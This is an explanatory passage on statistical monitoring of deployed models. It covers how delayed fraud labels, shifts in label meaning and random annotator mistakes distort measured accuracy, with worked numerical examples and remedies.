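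Late labels make a model look better than it is. At Ant International, about 65.5% of fraud labels had arrived 30 days after the payment. Suppose a model goes from missing 60 frauds a day to missing 90. After 30 days, the team knows of only about 59 of the 90. Comparing that with the final count of 60 for an older day would hide the increase. The team should instead compare it with the older day's count at 30 days, which was about 39. It can also divide the recent count by 0.655 to estimate the final count of 90, but this works only if victims still report fraud as quickly as before.

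The meaning of a label can change as well. If a bank's app adds a button for disputing payments, chargebacks may rise even though fraud has not. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) discusses monitoring for drift in surrogate labels, which stand in for the outcome of interest. It also recommends tracking the consequences for patients, such as shifts in treatment.

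Annotators make mistakes too, and these matter most when the model is good. Suppose they mislabel 5% of records at random in a task with two classes. A model that is actually wrong 5% of the time will appear wrong 9.5% of the time, because most of the annotators' mistakes fall on records that the model got right. Even if accuracy had not fallen, a team using 150 labels and a cut-off of 13 mistakes would confirm a fall about two times in three.

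The remedy is to measure the old accuracy with the same annotators and instructions. The apparent error rate then rises from 9.5% to 14% when the true rate rises from 5% to 10%. This increase is slightly smaller than the true one and the counts are noisier, so confirming the fall in accuracy takes about 300 labels instead of 150. Having two people label each record and settle their disagreements may be cheaper, if they do not make the same mistakes.
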